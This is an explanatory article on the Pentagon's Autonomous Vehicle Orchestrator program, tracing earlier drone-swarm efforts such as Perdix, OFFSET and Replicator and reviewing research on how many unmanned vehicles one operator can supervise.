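# The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator: software for one person to direct many drones

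## The November 2026 announcement and the terms it uses

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) is a US Department of Defense program (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) to develop software that lets one person direct many unmanned vehicles at once. The vehicles may be aircraft, boats or ground robots, and may come from different makers. Private companies write the software and compete for up to $100 million in prizes in the AVO Challenge, which the department opened in January 2026.

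The program is meant to address a staffing problem. Someone has to fly, steer or at least watch most military drones, so a unit with a hundred drones needs a lot of trained people. Cheaper drones do not help, because each one still needs the same amount of attention. Software that divided a job among the drones and kept track of them could, in principle, let one person do the work of a whole team. The main question about AVO is whether it does this in practice, and for how many drones.

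### The statement of 19 November

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO). According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a close rewrite of the release, the Pentagon describes AVO as a way to make a coordinated team out of unmanned systems that have little in common, across several "domains", the military word for settings such as air, land and sea.

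In most of the announcement, the department argues for putting software ahead of any single vehicle. It wants to give combat units large numbers of "consumable" drones, meaning drones cheap enough to lose, and expects those numbers to deter adversaries. But the numbers help only if troops can use the drones together as one force, which takes more than good vehicles. The program therefore focuses on the software that connects the vehicles. The department wants this software to be "vehicle-agnostic", meaning that it should work with any maker's machines. The contest's terms fit this aim. Companies had to deliver software alone, and it had to run with the military's existing machines after minimal changes, as NextGenDefense reported. The reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that someone can build connecting software good enough to rely on.

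Max Strasiser speaks for the program in the statement. He is a Navy SEAL, a senior chief petty officer (an enlisted rank) and the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt. He credited Maj. Zack Laser and his team with leading the effort. Strasiser said, without giving figures, that the software the Pentagon and industry are building will reduce the operator's workload, speed up responses and give commanders more options.

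The department also promised to publish the results when the contest is complete, but gave no date. The contest was therefore unfinished on 19 November, though the text describes much of it in the past tense.

In Newsroom America's version, AVO "enables" a single operator to direct a mixed fleet, which sounds like a working product. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quotes the opening line directly, and its wording is "designed to enable". That describes a purpose and leaves open whether anyone has achieved it. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and an unlikely source for Pentagon news, but its quotation is the more cautious of the two on this point.

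Work on the software was already ten months old in November 2026, though a reader who saw only Sputnik's headline would conclude that it had just started. Sputnik's own article gives January 2026 as the launch of the contest. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), one of the contest's organisers, published the launch announcement on 13 January, and it already describes the same software and the same purpose (DIU, 2026). The November text is a thin progress report with no new dated event, such as a winner, a completed test or a purchase.

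The word "swarms" in the headline is also Sputnik's addition, and appears in neither Newsroom America's rewrite nor DIU's launch announcement. Other outlets had made the same substitution earlier. DIU wrote that the contest's stages would tackle "increasingly complex portions of the problem", which NextGenDefense reported as increasingly complex swarm operations. The difference matters because a swarm is a particular kind of group, and the Pentagon has not asked for one by name.

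### What the department left out

Newsroom America's version doesn't mention company names, test results, the number of vehicles, cost, weapons, or a date for putting the software into service. It is a rewrite and may have left something out, but it probably didn't drop all six topics, because it follows the original almost word for word where it can be compared with Sputnik's quotation.

The contest was under way, and an organiser may have good reasons not to discuss competitors or their scores before the end. That would explain the missing names and results. It does less to explain the missing cost, since DIU had published the $100 million figure in January, or the missing number of vehicles, a requirement the department could state without favouring anyone.

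The most serious omission is the number of vehicles. "A mixed fleet" could mean three or three hundred. Directing three would be a convenience for the operator, while directing three hundred would change how many people a military unit needs and raise hard questions about whether the operator understood what the machines were doing.

The January and November announcements differ in tone on weapons. In January, Michael Dodd, then DIU's acting deputy director, said the software would directly affect the "lethality" of the vehicles. In the same announcement, Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directed another of the organising groups, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. In November, Strasiser said only that AVO puts the operator "at the center". That phrase fits both a system in which a person approves every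 action and one in which a person sets a goal and can call a halt.

### Drones, autonomy and swarms

The vocabulary is easier to keep straight with a civil example. Suppose that a kayaker is missing somewhere along 20 kilometres of coast.

A person steers a **remotely piloted drone** by hand from a distance. For example, a rescue worker could fly a small quadcopter along the shore with two thumb sticks while watching its camera feed. This takes all her attention, and if she puts the controller down, the drone may hover or fly home, but the search stops.

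An **autonomous vehicle** does the moment-to-moment driving or flying itself. On the day of the Pentagon's statement, Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh company, happened to demonstrate one, a Black Hawk helicopter, at an airport in Tennessee. The helicopter took off, followed the terrain at 300 feet, steered around obstacles, checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and hazards, and landed. Soldier Systems (2026) carried the company's release. Operators planned and started the mission, watched it from ground stations and changed it in flight, but they did not fly the aircraft. They sent commands to hold position from more than 45 nautical miles away. The company says its system needs neither continuous remote piloting nor an unbroken radio link.

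Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and people still had plenty to do. The release also refers to "operators", in the plural, and to one helicopter. Onboard autonomy frees a person from steering by hand, but it does not by itself let one person direct many machines, because somebody still has to decide what each machine should do next and notice when something has gone wrong.

A **swarm** is a group of unmanned vehicles that share information and adjust to one another. Most drone light shows are not swarms in this sense, although people often use the word for any large number of drones flying together. The show's designers compute every drone's path beforehand, and each drone follows its own path using satellite positioning and a clock. If one drops out, the others continue on their paths without adjusting, leaving a dark spot in the picture.

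Ten drones now search for the kayaker. Each is assigned 2 kilometres of coast, which takes 30 minutes to search, but one fails at take-off. If the group works like a light show, the other nine search only their own stretches, and a tenth of the coast goes unsearched. If the group is a swarm, the nine detect the loss and divide the whole 20 kilometres among themselves, at about 2.2 kilometres each. Ignoring the time needed to change position, they search the whole coast in a little over 33 minutes. If the tenth drone had failed halfway through its stretch, the others would also have needed a record of how far it got, which is why shared information belongs in the definition.

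Whether a group of drones is a swarm in the strict sense depends on how it copes when its plan no longer fits the facts. A high count proves little, because a very small crew can fly hundreds of drones in a light show. Defence reporters use "swarm" more loosely. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*, applies it to AI-controlled drones that the Air Force wants for guarding its bases. In such cases, one has to look at what the drones do before calling them a swarm in the strict sense.

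A **mixed fleet** consists of vehicles of different types and makers that are directed together. On the coast, that might be quadcopters over the beaches, a longer-range aircraft offshore and an unmanned boat to reach the kayaker. The machines differ in speed, range and what they can carry, and often in the format of the commands they accept, so nobody can simply give them equal shares of the shore. Scout AI's Fury Orchestrator is a military example. According to NextGenDefense, Fury takes spoken commands, checks a mission plan, gives each ground vehicle and drone a role, and then monitors their progress and changes the tasks as needed. This is the company's own account, and it includes little about how well the product performs.

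Fury is also an **orchestrator**, software that sits between a human operator and a group of vehicles and plans, assigns and monitors the vehicles' tasks. Engineers also use the word for civilian software, such as a program that decides which self-driving delivery vans at a depot should charge, load or wait. DIU defined the military kind as technology that translates a commander's intent, which may be expressed by voice, text or touch, into action by machines.

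Donovan gave more detail in January, saying that an operator should be able to state desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". The rescue worker might say: "Search the coast from the harbour to the lighthouse, rocks first, keep the boat out of the shallows, and finish before dark." The desired effect is a searched coast, the priority is the rocks, the constraint is that the boat must avoid the shallows, and the deadline is nightfall. The orchestrator has to choose the aircraft and plan the routes, since she has specified neither.

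An orchestrator and a swarm can produce the same result by different means. When the tenth drone fails, an orchestrator running on the rescue worker's console can reassign that drone's stretch of coast. The drones need a link to the console for this, but not to each other. In a swarm, the drones reassign the stretch among themselves, and can carry on if the link to the console fails. An orchestrator can also give a whole swarm a single task, as though it were one vehicle. The Pentagon asked for an orchestrator for mixed fleets, which a company could supply without building a swarm, though the overlap makes the headlines about swarm software understandable.

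### The offices behind the program, and Project Agincourt

Three offices recur in the documents. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for the military, and DIU's *Autonomous Warfare* calls the unit a "commercial engine" that runs selection competitions for unmanned systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which Donovan directed when the contest opened, continues part of Replicator, an earlier Pentagon initiative to field thousands of cheap drones. The department announced the third office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS), on 1 July 2026. It directs most Pentagon drone programs and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), reports to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg.

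DIU and DAWG launched the contest together with the Navy. Neither of the two appears in Newsroom America's version of the November statement, where the program's voice is Strasiser. His title there covers both Project Agincourt and DRPM-UxS, most naturally as chief operating officer of the two together. (The text has "Program Manager" where the founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, has "Portfolio Manager".)

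The statement does not explain Project Agincourt, but reporting from the following weeks does. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone work under a single headquarters with a four-star commander. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed this headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico on 30 September. The command did not yet exist, despite the headline of the first report, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and the project's leaders aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027.

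Those leaders are Strasiser and Owen West, the project's chief executive, and both report directly to Hegseth. West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, took leave from his post as director of DIU. Strasiser earlier led development of unmanned boats and aircraft at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, a Navy special operations unit. In a memo of 30 November they set the project's first deadlines: guidance to the forces by 4 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month, and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote that the secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

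Hegseth took the name from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which English archers with longbows defeated a larger and better-armoured French army. He compared cheap drones to the longbows and expensive older weapons to the armour. Vincent notes that Hegseth did not mention that France won the Hundred Years' War.

The November statement does not explain how AVO and the command for unmanned vehicles fit together, though such a command would have clear reasons to want software like AVO. The visible link is through people and offices. Strasiser works for both, and DRPM-UxS is hosting an industry day called *Project Agincourt* in Reston, Virginia, on 15 December 2026. Registration filled up even though DRPM-UxS limited each company to two representatives.

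## Earlier attempts to control groups of drones

The Pentagon had worked on groups of drones for about ten years before it opened the AVO Challenge. It learned fairly early that a hundred small drones can fly together. Making it possible for one person to put such a group to useful work took longer. By the end of 2025, none of its public projects had shown that an ordinary soldier could direct a group made up of whatever machines a unit had.

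### Perdix, 2016

In October 2016, three Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 tiny drones over China Lake, California. MIT engineering students had designed the drone, called Perdix, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory had been adapting it for military use since 2013. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which ran the test with the Navy, wanted teams of small, cheap drones to take over missions that only large, expensive aircraft had flown.

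The jets ejected the drones from their flare dispensers at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius. The Department of Defense reported that the drones, built entirely from commercial components, withstood the launch. They then flew four short tasks. According to International Business Times' *Military Drones*, the drones, which had a wingspan of 12 inches, made three attempts to hover over a target and then formed a circle 100 metres wide.

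People presumably chose the tasks, but the Perdix drones worked out among themselves which went where. William Roper, who directed the office, said they were not "pre-programmed synchronized individuals" and had no leader, so drones could join or leave without breaking up the group. By that description, Perdix was a swarm in the strict sense.

Roper also said that every Perdix communicated with every other. A group of 103 drones has 5,253 possible pairs. The office hoped to have Perdix built in batches of 1,000, and a group that size has 499,500. Drones that broadcast to all their neighbours at once need far fewer transmissions than drones that message each other separately, but they still share the same airtime, so a method that works for a hundred drones may fail for a thousand.

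The test left out most of what an operator would need. All the drones were of one type, so nobody had to decide which drone suited which job. The tasks were also only movements, such as forming a circle. These show that drones can coordinate, but if a commander wants to know what is behind the next building, somebody still has to turn that goal into movements.

### OFFSET, 2017 to 2021

In 2017, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started a program called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) to give small infantry units up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. Timothy Chung managed the program. In one of Chung's earlier projects, two people had controlled 50 unmanned aircraft at once, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023).

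Chung said he did not want hundreds of soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands" (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). He also thought that lessons from controlling one robot, or five, would not apply to controlling a hundred.

DARPA split every order into layers. The operator picks a *tactic*, which is a job for a group of robots, such as looking at a building from all sides. Software breaks the tactic down into *primitives*, the actions of a single robot, such as flying to a point. Each primitive relies on *algorithms*, such as one that finds a clear path. The operator chooses only the tactic and never steers the robots.

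Two companies, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system on this pattern. Raytheon's shows the division of work clearly, and Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe it step by step. One person, the "swarm commander", wears a virtual reality headset and sees the site from above in three dimensions. Suppose she wants to inspect a church:

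1. She assigns the inspection tactic to the church. She can name the vehicles herself, but she doesn't have to.
2. A program called the dispatcher looks for idle vehicles with the right equipment and picks the nearest ones. The job takes five drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone climbs to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route with its onboard computer.
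4. The drones descend near the church, look for anything of interest and fly home. If a battery runs low, another drone can take over.

The commander decides what to inspect and in what order, while the software chooses the vehicles and the routes. She usually starts from a mission plan the team has prepared and tested in simulation, and adds orders as needed.

#### The final experiment

OFFSET ended with a field experiment at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in a training village about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. The organisers put up 1,901 printed square codes to represent things such as people, hazards and useful information. Some of the codes had small transmitters that could disable a passing robot, as an enemy might. The codes made the outcome easy to measure, but they also made the robots' job easier, because reading a code is much simpler than recognising the thing it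 represents.

Before the DARPA experiment, Janes reported that each company would try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles. Neither did so with real vehicles. Raytheon's team had planned to bring at least 250 vehicles but brought 183 (139 drones and 44 ground robots). Its operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. The simulated drones added to the operator's workload but could not block a real drone's path, so the total of 160 overstates the physical achievement.

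Northrop Grumman brought 274 vehicles, and one operator used a laptop and mouse to control 174 of them at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This was the program's best result. The 174 were real vehicles, including quadcopters, winged aircraft and wheeled robots.

Taranta and colleagues describe an opening plan that required few orders. Three winged aircraft surveyed the site first. A minute later, quadcopters searched three areas from above, and a minute after that, the ground robots set off along two routes. The operator used nine tactics and 14 marks on the map to deploy every available vehicle. In a run with 100 vehicles, the robots found 600 of the coded objects in about 20 minutes.

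#### Jams, batteries and support staff

The vehicles had more trouble once they were moving. Brown and Adams analysed the logs of Raytheon's session on 16 November, when the team laid out 91 vehicles and deployed 74. GPS could misplace a vehicle by up to 5 metres, so the crew kept the vehicles 5 metres apart, in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately kept small. As many drones as possible took off at the start, as planned, and they got in each other's way. A blocked drone has to hover while it looks for a new route, which drains a battery that lasts only 10 to 20 minutes.

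The commander responded by hand, mostly between the fifth and fifteenth minutes, nudging some vehicles, stopping others and giving new jobs to those still waiting. The software was supposed to remove this kind of vehicle-by-vehicle work. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the commander's estimated workload also frequently crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time.

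Before the exercise, the same researchers had run 800 simulated launches at the site. Drones that started only 2 metres apart had the fewest blockages but spent the most time blocked. There were few new blockages because drones that got stuck stayed stuck. Congestion can therefore be severe even when the number of blockages is low, so the total time lost is a better measure.

A commander beside Northrop Grumman's operator watched the situation and decided what to do next, and the operator entered the orders. An engineer monitored the condition of the vehicles, an officer ran field operations, a network engineer assisted, and eight or nine people helped with logistics, deployment and safety. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about 12 or 13 vehicles per person.

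I don't think this ratio is the right way to judge the control software, which did let one person direct 174 vehicles, and some of the helpers were safety staff needed for the test. But an army that wants to use fewer people has to count the helpers too. Raytheon's team, for example, swapped batteries by hand, and keeping one drone in the air for a 3.5-hour session takes 11 batteries if each lasts 20 minutes, or 21 if each lasts 10.

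One contractor, Sentien Robotics, tried to automate this work with a trailer that launches, recovers and charges drones. The trailer worked with Northrop Grumman's system, but Taranta and colleagues found it better suited to small numbers of drones or to launching them one after another, because many drones taking off together would crowd its two pads.

#### What OFFSET left unsolved

Northrop Grumman's robots did well at reconnaissance but poorly at most later tasks. The mission had four phases, from deployment and reconnaissance to seizing part of the village. The team took part mainly in the first phase because the ground robots could not judge their position precisely enough to enter buildings. When robots failed at their tasks, the operator sometimes had no useful orders to give, and vehicles stood idle. Taranta and colleagues attribute this to the hardware and missing automation rather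 than the control software. Their explanation is plausible, but they built the software and may be inclined to defend it.

Communication was another weak point. Raytheon's vehicles all communicated through a central mobile-phone base station and lost contact when a building or tree blocked the signal. Northrop Grumman's vehicles used a mesh network, in which they passed messages to each other, but they depended on one central program for their tactics. If that program failed, nobody could command the group. In the previous section's terms, this is more an orchestrator than a swarm. An earlier OFFSET experiment had tried a remedy from another contractor, Heron Systems, that let vehicles receive tasks through their neighbours when they had no direct link to the operator.

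The largest gap concerned the operators. Everyone on Northrop Grumman's core team was an expert in the system, and nearly all had taken part in earlier field experiments. A DARPA contractor told Steinquest that the next step, at an Army event in early 2022, was to train a soldier to run the swarm in place of "our engineer". In DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), Chung said at the end of the program that the capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". But DARPA had announced no timetable for putting them into service.

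### Replicator, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative, which was to field "multiple thousands" of unmanned vehicles in several domains by August 2025. The vehicles had to be "attritable", or cheap enough to risk losing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

Hicks was thinking of China, whose military was modernising quickly, and of the Pentagon's habit of developing promising prototypes and then failing to buy them in quantity. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, puts the plan's cost at about $1 billion over two years. Chinese state television covered the plan within days and produced a hologram of Hicks standing beside a newscaster.

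Replicator was primarily a program for buying vehicles. The first batch included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles before it strikes). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) describes the second batch, which added small reconnaissance drones for Army companies, another loitering munition and some classified unmanned boats. Many of these vehicles came from different companies. The Pentagon had to find software for vehicles it had already chosen, whereas OFFSET's two teams had chosen and modified their vehicles to fit their software.

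#### ORIENT and ACT

The software came after the first vehicles. Hicks approved the first batch of vehicles in December 2023. Two months later, a DIU official said the second batch would also focus on software that lets the platforms work together (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next*). Hicks evidently took this seriously, because military services had to find their own money for any vehicle they wanted to add to the second batch, and she made an exception only for the connecting software.

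DIU announced the contractors in November 2024. It had split the work into two projects:

| Project | Purpose | Bids | Chosen for prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) | Keep the links for command and control working under difficult conditions | 130 proposals from 119 companies | Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI, Viasat |
| Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) | Coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles automatically | 165 proposals from 132 companies | Anduril Industries, L3Harris Technologies, Swarm Aero |

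The figures for both come from Breaking Defense. The split makes sense given OFFSET. A drone that loses contact behind a building has a networking problem, which better task planning won't fix. Ten drones that all head for the same building need better coordination, even if their radio links are perfect.

ACT is AVO's closest predecessor. C4ISRNet's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) explains that ACT's software was to work with all the aircraft, boats and ground vehicles bought through Replicator. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) called such software the "glue" of the initiative.

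L3Harris (2024) said its prototype would be able to operate hundreds or even thousands of vehicles at once. Anduril said in an announcement carried by ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), that its Lattice software would coordinate thousands, even without satellite navigation or reliable communications. Both companies had just won contracts to build prototypes and were describing what they intended to do. The best public result for one operator was still the 174 vehicles of 2021, on a site 300 metres across.

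DIU chose the ACT companies nine months before Replicator's deadline, after the department had picked most of the vehicles. The companies had little time to fit their software to machines that others had designed.

#### The boats off California

A Navy test off California in July 2025 showed how hard it was to control groups of drones. One autonomous boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat, from a different maker, ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went overboard, but rescuers got him out and he declined medical care.

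David Jeans reported both accidents for Reuters in August 2025. His source, who had direct knowledge of them, blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. ACT was supposed to make that connection reliable.

Two of Jeans's sources said that DIU then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the boats' control software. Jeans does not identify this as the ACT contract. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. Two accidents cannot show that a design is unsound, and tests exist to find faults. But these tests involved a handful of boats, and Replicator's software was meant for thousands of vehicles.

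#### How far Replicator fell short

Replicator missed its target by a wide margin, though the exact number of drones delivered is classified. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase at DIU until summer 2025, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones" and that thousands more were on contract and still being built, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Responsible Statecraft noted that the Congressional Research Service also put the number in the hundreds.

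Some of those involved nevertheless count Replicator as a success. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reported Allen's view that the goal had been on track when he left. Others argue that the real purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys things. Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator "was never just about buying drones". They also have a fair point about money, since Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and passed no regular one for 2025.

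The official announcement of November 2024 said the selected systems would be in the field by August 2025, so drones still on the assembly line then did not meet the target. Late budgets don't fully explain the shortfall. The Wall Street Journal found software failures and unreliable hardware as well as manufacturing delays, according to WJBC.

In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had moved from DIU to DAWG, which was newly formed under US Special Operations Command. By then, Replicator had bought vehicles faster than it had found a way to use them together.

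### Combat use in Ukraine

Ukraine has used drones in combat on a far larger scale than any American test, but one of its best-known successes owes little to software for directing many drones at once. The sea drones that drove back Russia's Black Sea Fleet are mostly remote-controlled, as Jeans points out, and cost about $250,000 each. The US Navy wanted boats that could move as a swarm without human command, which is harder, at a price of up to a few million dollars per boat. Ukraine's results are good evidence that cheap drones are effective, but much weaker evidence that one operator can direct many of them.

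The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets one operator control a group of reconnaissance and strike drones, according to InternetUA's *Українська технологія для запуску роїв дронів зацікавила Пентагон* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Forbes article. The drones fly autonomously while the operator watches through their cameras and decides when one releases a munition. The system usually includes a device about the size of a smartphone that can be installed on new or existing drones.

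In June 2026 the US drone maker Powerus announced a partnership with Swarmer. Powerus is one of 48 companies in Drone Dominance, a Pentagon competition for cheap attack drones, and hopes that Swarmer's software will give it an advantage. Powerus's head, Brett Velicovich, argues that every drone should have some kind of swarm technology because American factories will soon produce more drones than the military has people to fly. AVO addresses the same staffing problem.

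Velicovich also says that the technology has proved effective in combat. He may well be right, but he is selling it and gives no figures for missions flown or drones lost. Neither the summary nor the Pentagon's November statement on AVO includes the number of drones one operator controls.

He also says that success in an attack with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera, depends about 99% on the operator. This is a good reason to want software that lets each operator do more, but it makes the claim harder to assess. If skill matters that much, the software has to replace most of it before one person can handle several such drones at once. Only independent results from the front could show whether Swarmer's software does that.

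### The gap at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, the Pentagon had evidence that most parts of what it wanted could work separately. Perdix had shown that drones of a single type could organise themselves. OFFSET had shown that one expert could direct well over a hundred air and ground vehicles, provided that experts had prepared them. But OFFSET had included no boats, and its two teams had spent four years adapting their vehicles and software to each other.

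A military unit cannot work like that. It has to use the drones it receives, which may come from rival companies and change from year to year, and its operators have other duties to train for. The unit would need software that can accept a new maker's aircraft or boat without months of engineering and that operators can learn in a reasonable time. The collision off California suggests that adding new makers' vehicles was still difficult, even with only two boats and with engineers standing by. Ease of learning had received less attention, since the people who operated the system in OFFSET's final experiment had also built it.

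Both requirements went into the AVO Challenge, which DAWG and its partners opened less than two months after the Pentagon had confirmed Replicator's move.

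## How many machines one person can supervise

Northrop Grumman's operator directed 174 vehicles in 2021, yet people in laboratory studies have struggled with four. These results are compatible because the machines differed in how often they needed a person. Researchers have tried to quantify this effect since the early 2000s.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise without neglecting any of them. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine works acceptably unattended. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to redirect it. While one machine works alone, the operator can attend to others, so:

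fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The 1 stands for the machine that has the operator's attention at the moment.

If each drone in a coastal search flies well for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, is 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. If spoken orders cut the 10 seconds to 5, fan-out rises to 11. But speech recognition can make errors, so a careful operator checks the software's interpretation of the order before the drone sets off. If the check takes 5 seconds, the total returns to 10 seconds and fan-out to 6.

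With six drones, this operator is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four drones would occupy this operator 67% of the time and five would occupy them 83%, so four is a more realistic figure.

Fan-out also depends heavily on the machines and the task. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for prize money to find 10 targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots at work. They kept the controls the same throughout.

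| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

With the same controls, people could keep between one and nine robots busy. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, also varied in a smaller experiment in *Plan or not* (2014). In a simulated search and rescue, it was 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it could not.

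A high fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44 because a slow robot takes longer to run into a problem.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. This overestimated it, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot. So Olsen and Wood instead timed how long robots worked between orders and divided that by the interaction time.

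*FleetScape* (2026) applies this version to inspection drones that a person supervises on a mixed-reality map. In preliminary studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interventions were relaunches after charging, and each relaunch took 5 seconds. The rest were either manual control, which took about 38 seconds, or setting a new route, which took about 51. Those figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

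### Waiting for the operator

The basic formula assumes that machines need help one at a time and that the operator notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption by adding waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the coastal search waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 6 to 50 ÷ 25 + 1 = 3.

Waits can be long even when the operator has plenty of free time on average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots learning to handle objects would take up only 8.5% to 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. The estimate is extrapolated from a single robot and, as the paper acknowledges, sets no limit on simultaneous alerts. If two robots get stuck at the same time, one has to wait. That delay is usually harmless for a robot arm on a bench, but it may be too long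 for a drone with a low battery.

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a military mission. The aircraft flew themselves, while the participants watched their schedules and changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Unexpected events occurred seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in the other. The participants worked in four groups of three, and each group had a different amount of software help, from a plain table of times to a system that acted by itself unless the person objected.

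Including the waits cut the predicted capacity in the busy session by 36% for the group with the most automation and by up to 67% for other groups. Queues caused relatively little of this loss, with an average wait of 35 seconds. Waits that occurred because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed something averaged 264 seconds, and they made up 63% of all waiting in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one.

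With only three people per group, the exact percentages would probably change in a larger study. But the main finding suggests that faster controls won't solve the problem, because spoken orders shorten the time it takes to redirect an aircraft but don't help when the operator has forgotten about it.

### Orders to groups

In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, each machine needed its own order, and operators managed between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. OFFSET's operators managed far more because one order could send out a whole group.

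By the same arithmetic, an operator who can handle six drones at 50 and 10 seconds can handle six groups. If each group has 20 drones, that makes 120, and adding a drone to a group requires no extra orders. The formula limits the number of groups but not their size. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an online study of large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks in which performance did not level off as robots were added, whereas Olsen and Wood's work had suggested a plateau at about eight robots.

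Individual drones still have faults, however. Suppose that each of the 120 drones needs 10 seconds of individual help once every 20 minutes. Together they need 1,200 seconds, or the full 20 minutes, which leaves the operator no time to give orders. In a large fleet, the number of drones one person can supervise is therefore likely to be limited by how often individual drones need help.

Each of these interruptions takes more effort to handle in a mixed fleet. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator who turns to a different kind of robot has to recall what it can do, as well as where it is and what it was doing. They thought catching up in this way was probably the largest constraint on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

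### Two commanders and about 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker studied this question with real vehicles in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). During OFFSET's final experiment, they recorded the heart rate, breathing, posture and speech of the two people who took turns commanding Raytheon's swarm. A program used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

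The researchers answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title. Over 12 shifts, only about 3% of 12,181 usable estimates reached overload, and the longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

The study gives a fair answer to whether a trained person can do the job, but it is a poorer guide to how workload grows with the number of vehicles, since four of the 12 shifts involved 31 vehicles or fewer. The number of vehicles alone also cannot explain when overload was worst. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, was held indoors on a rainy day with 26 simulated vehicles. The longest spell of overload came while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles.

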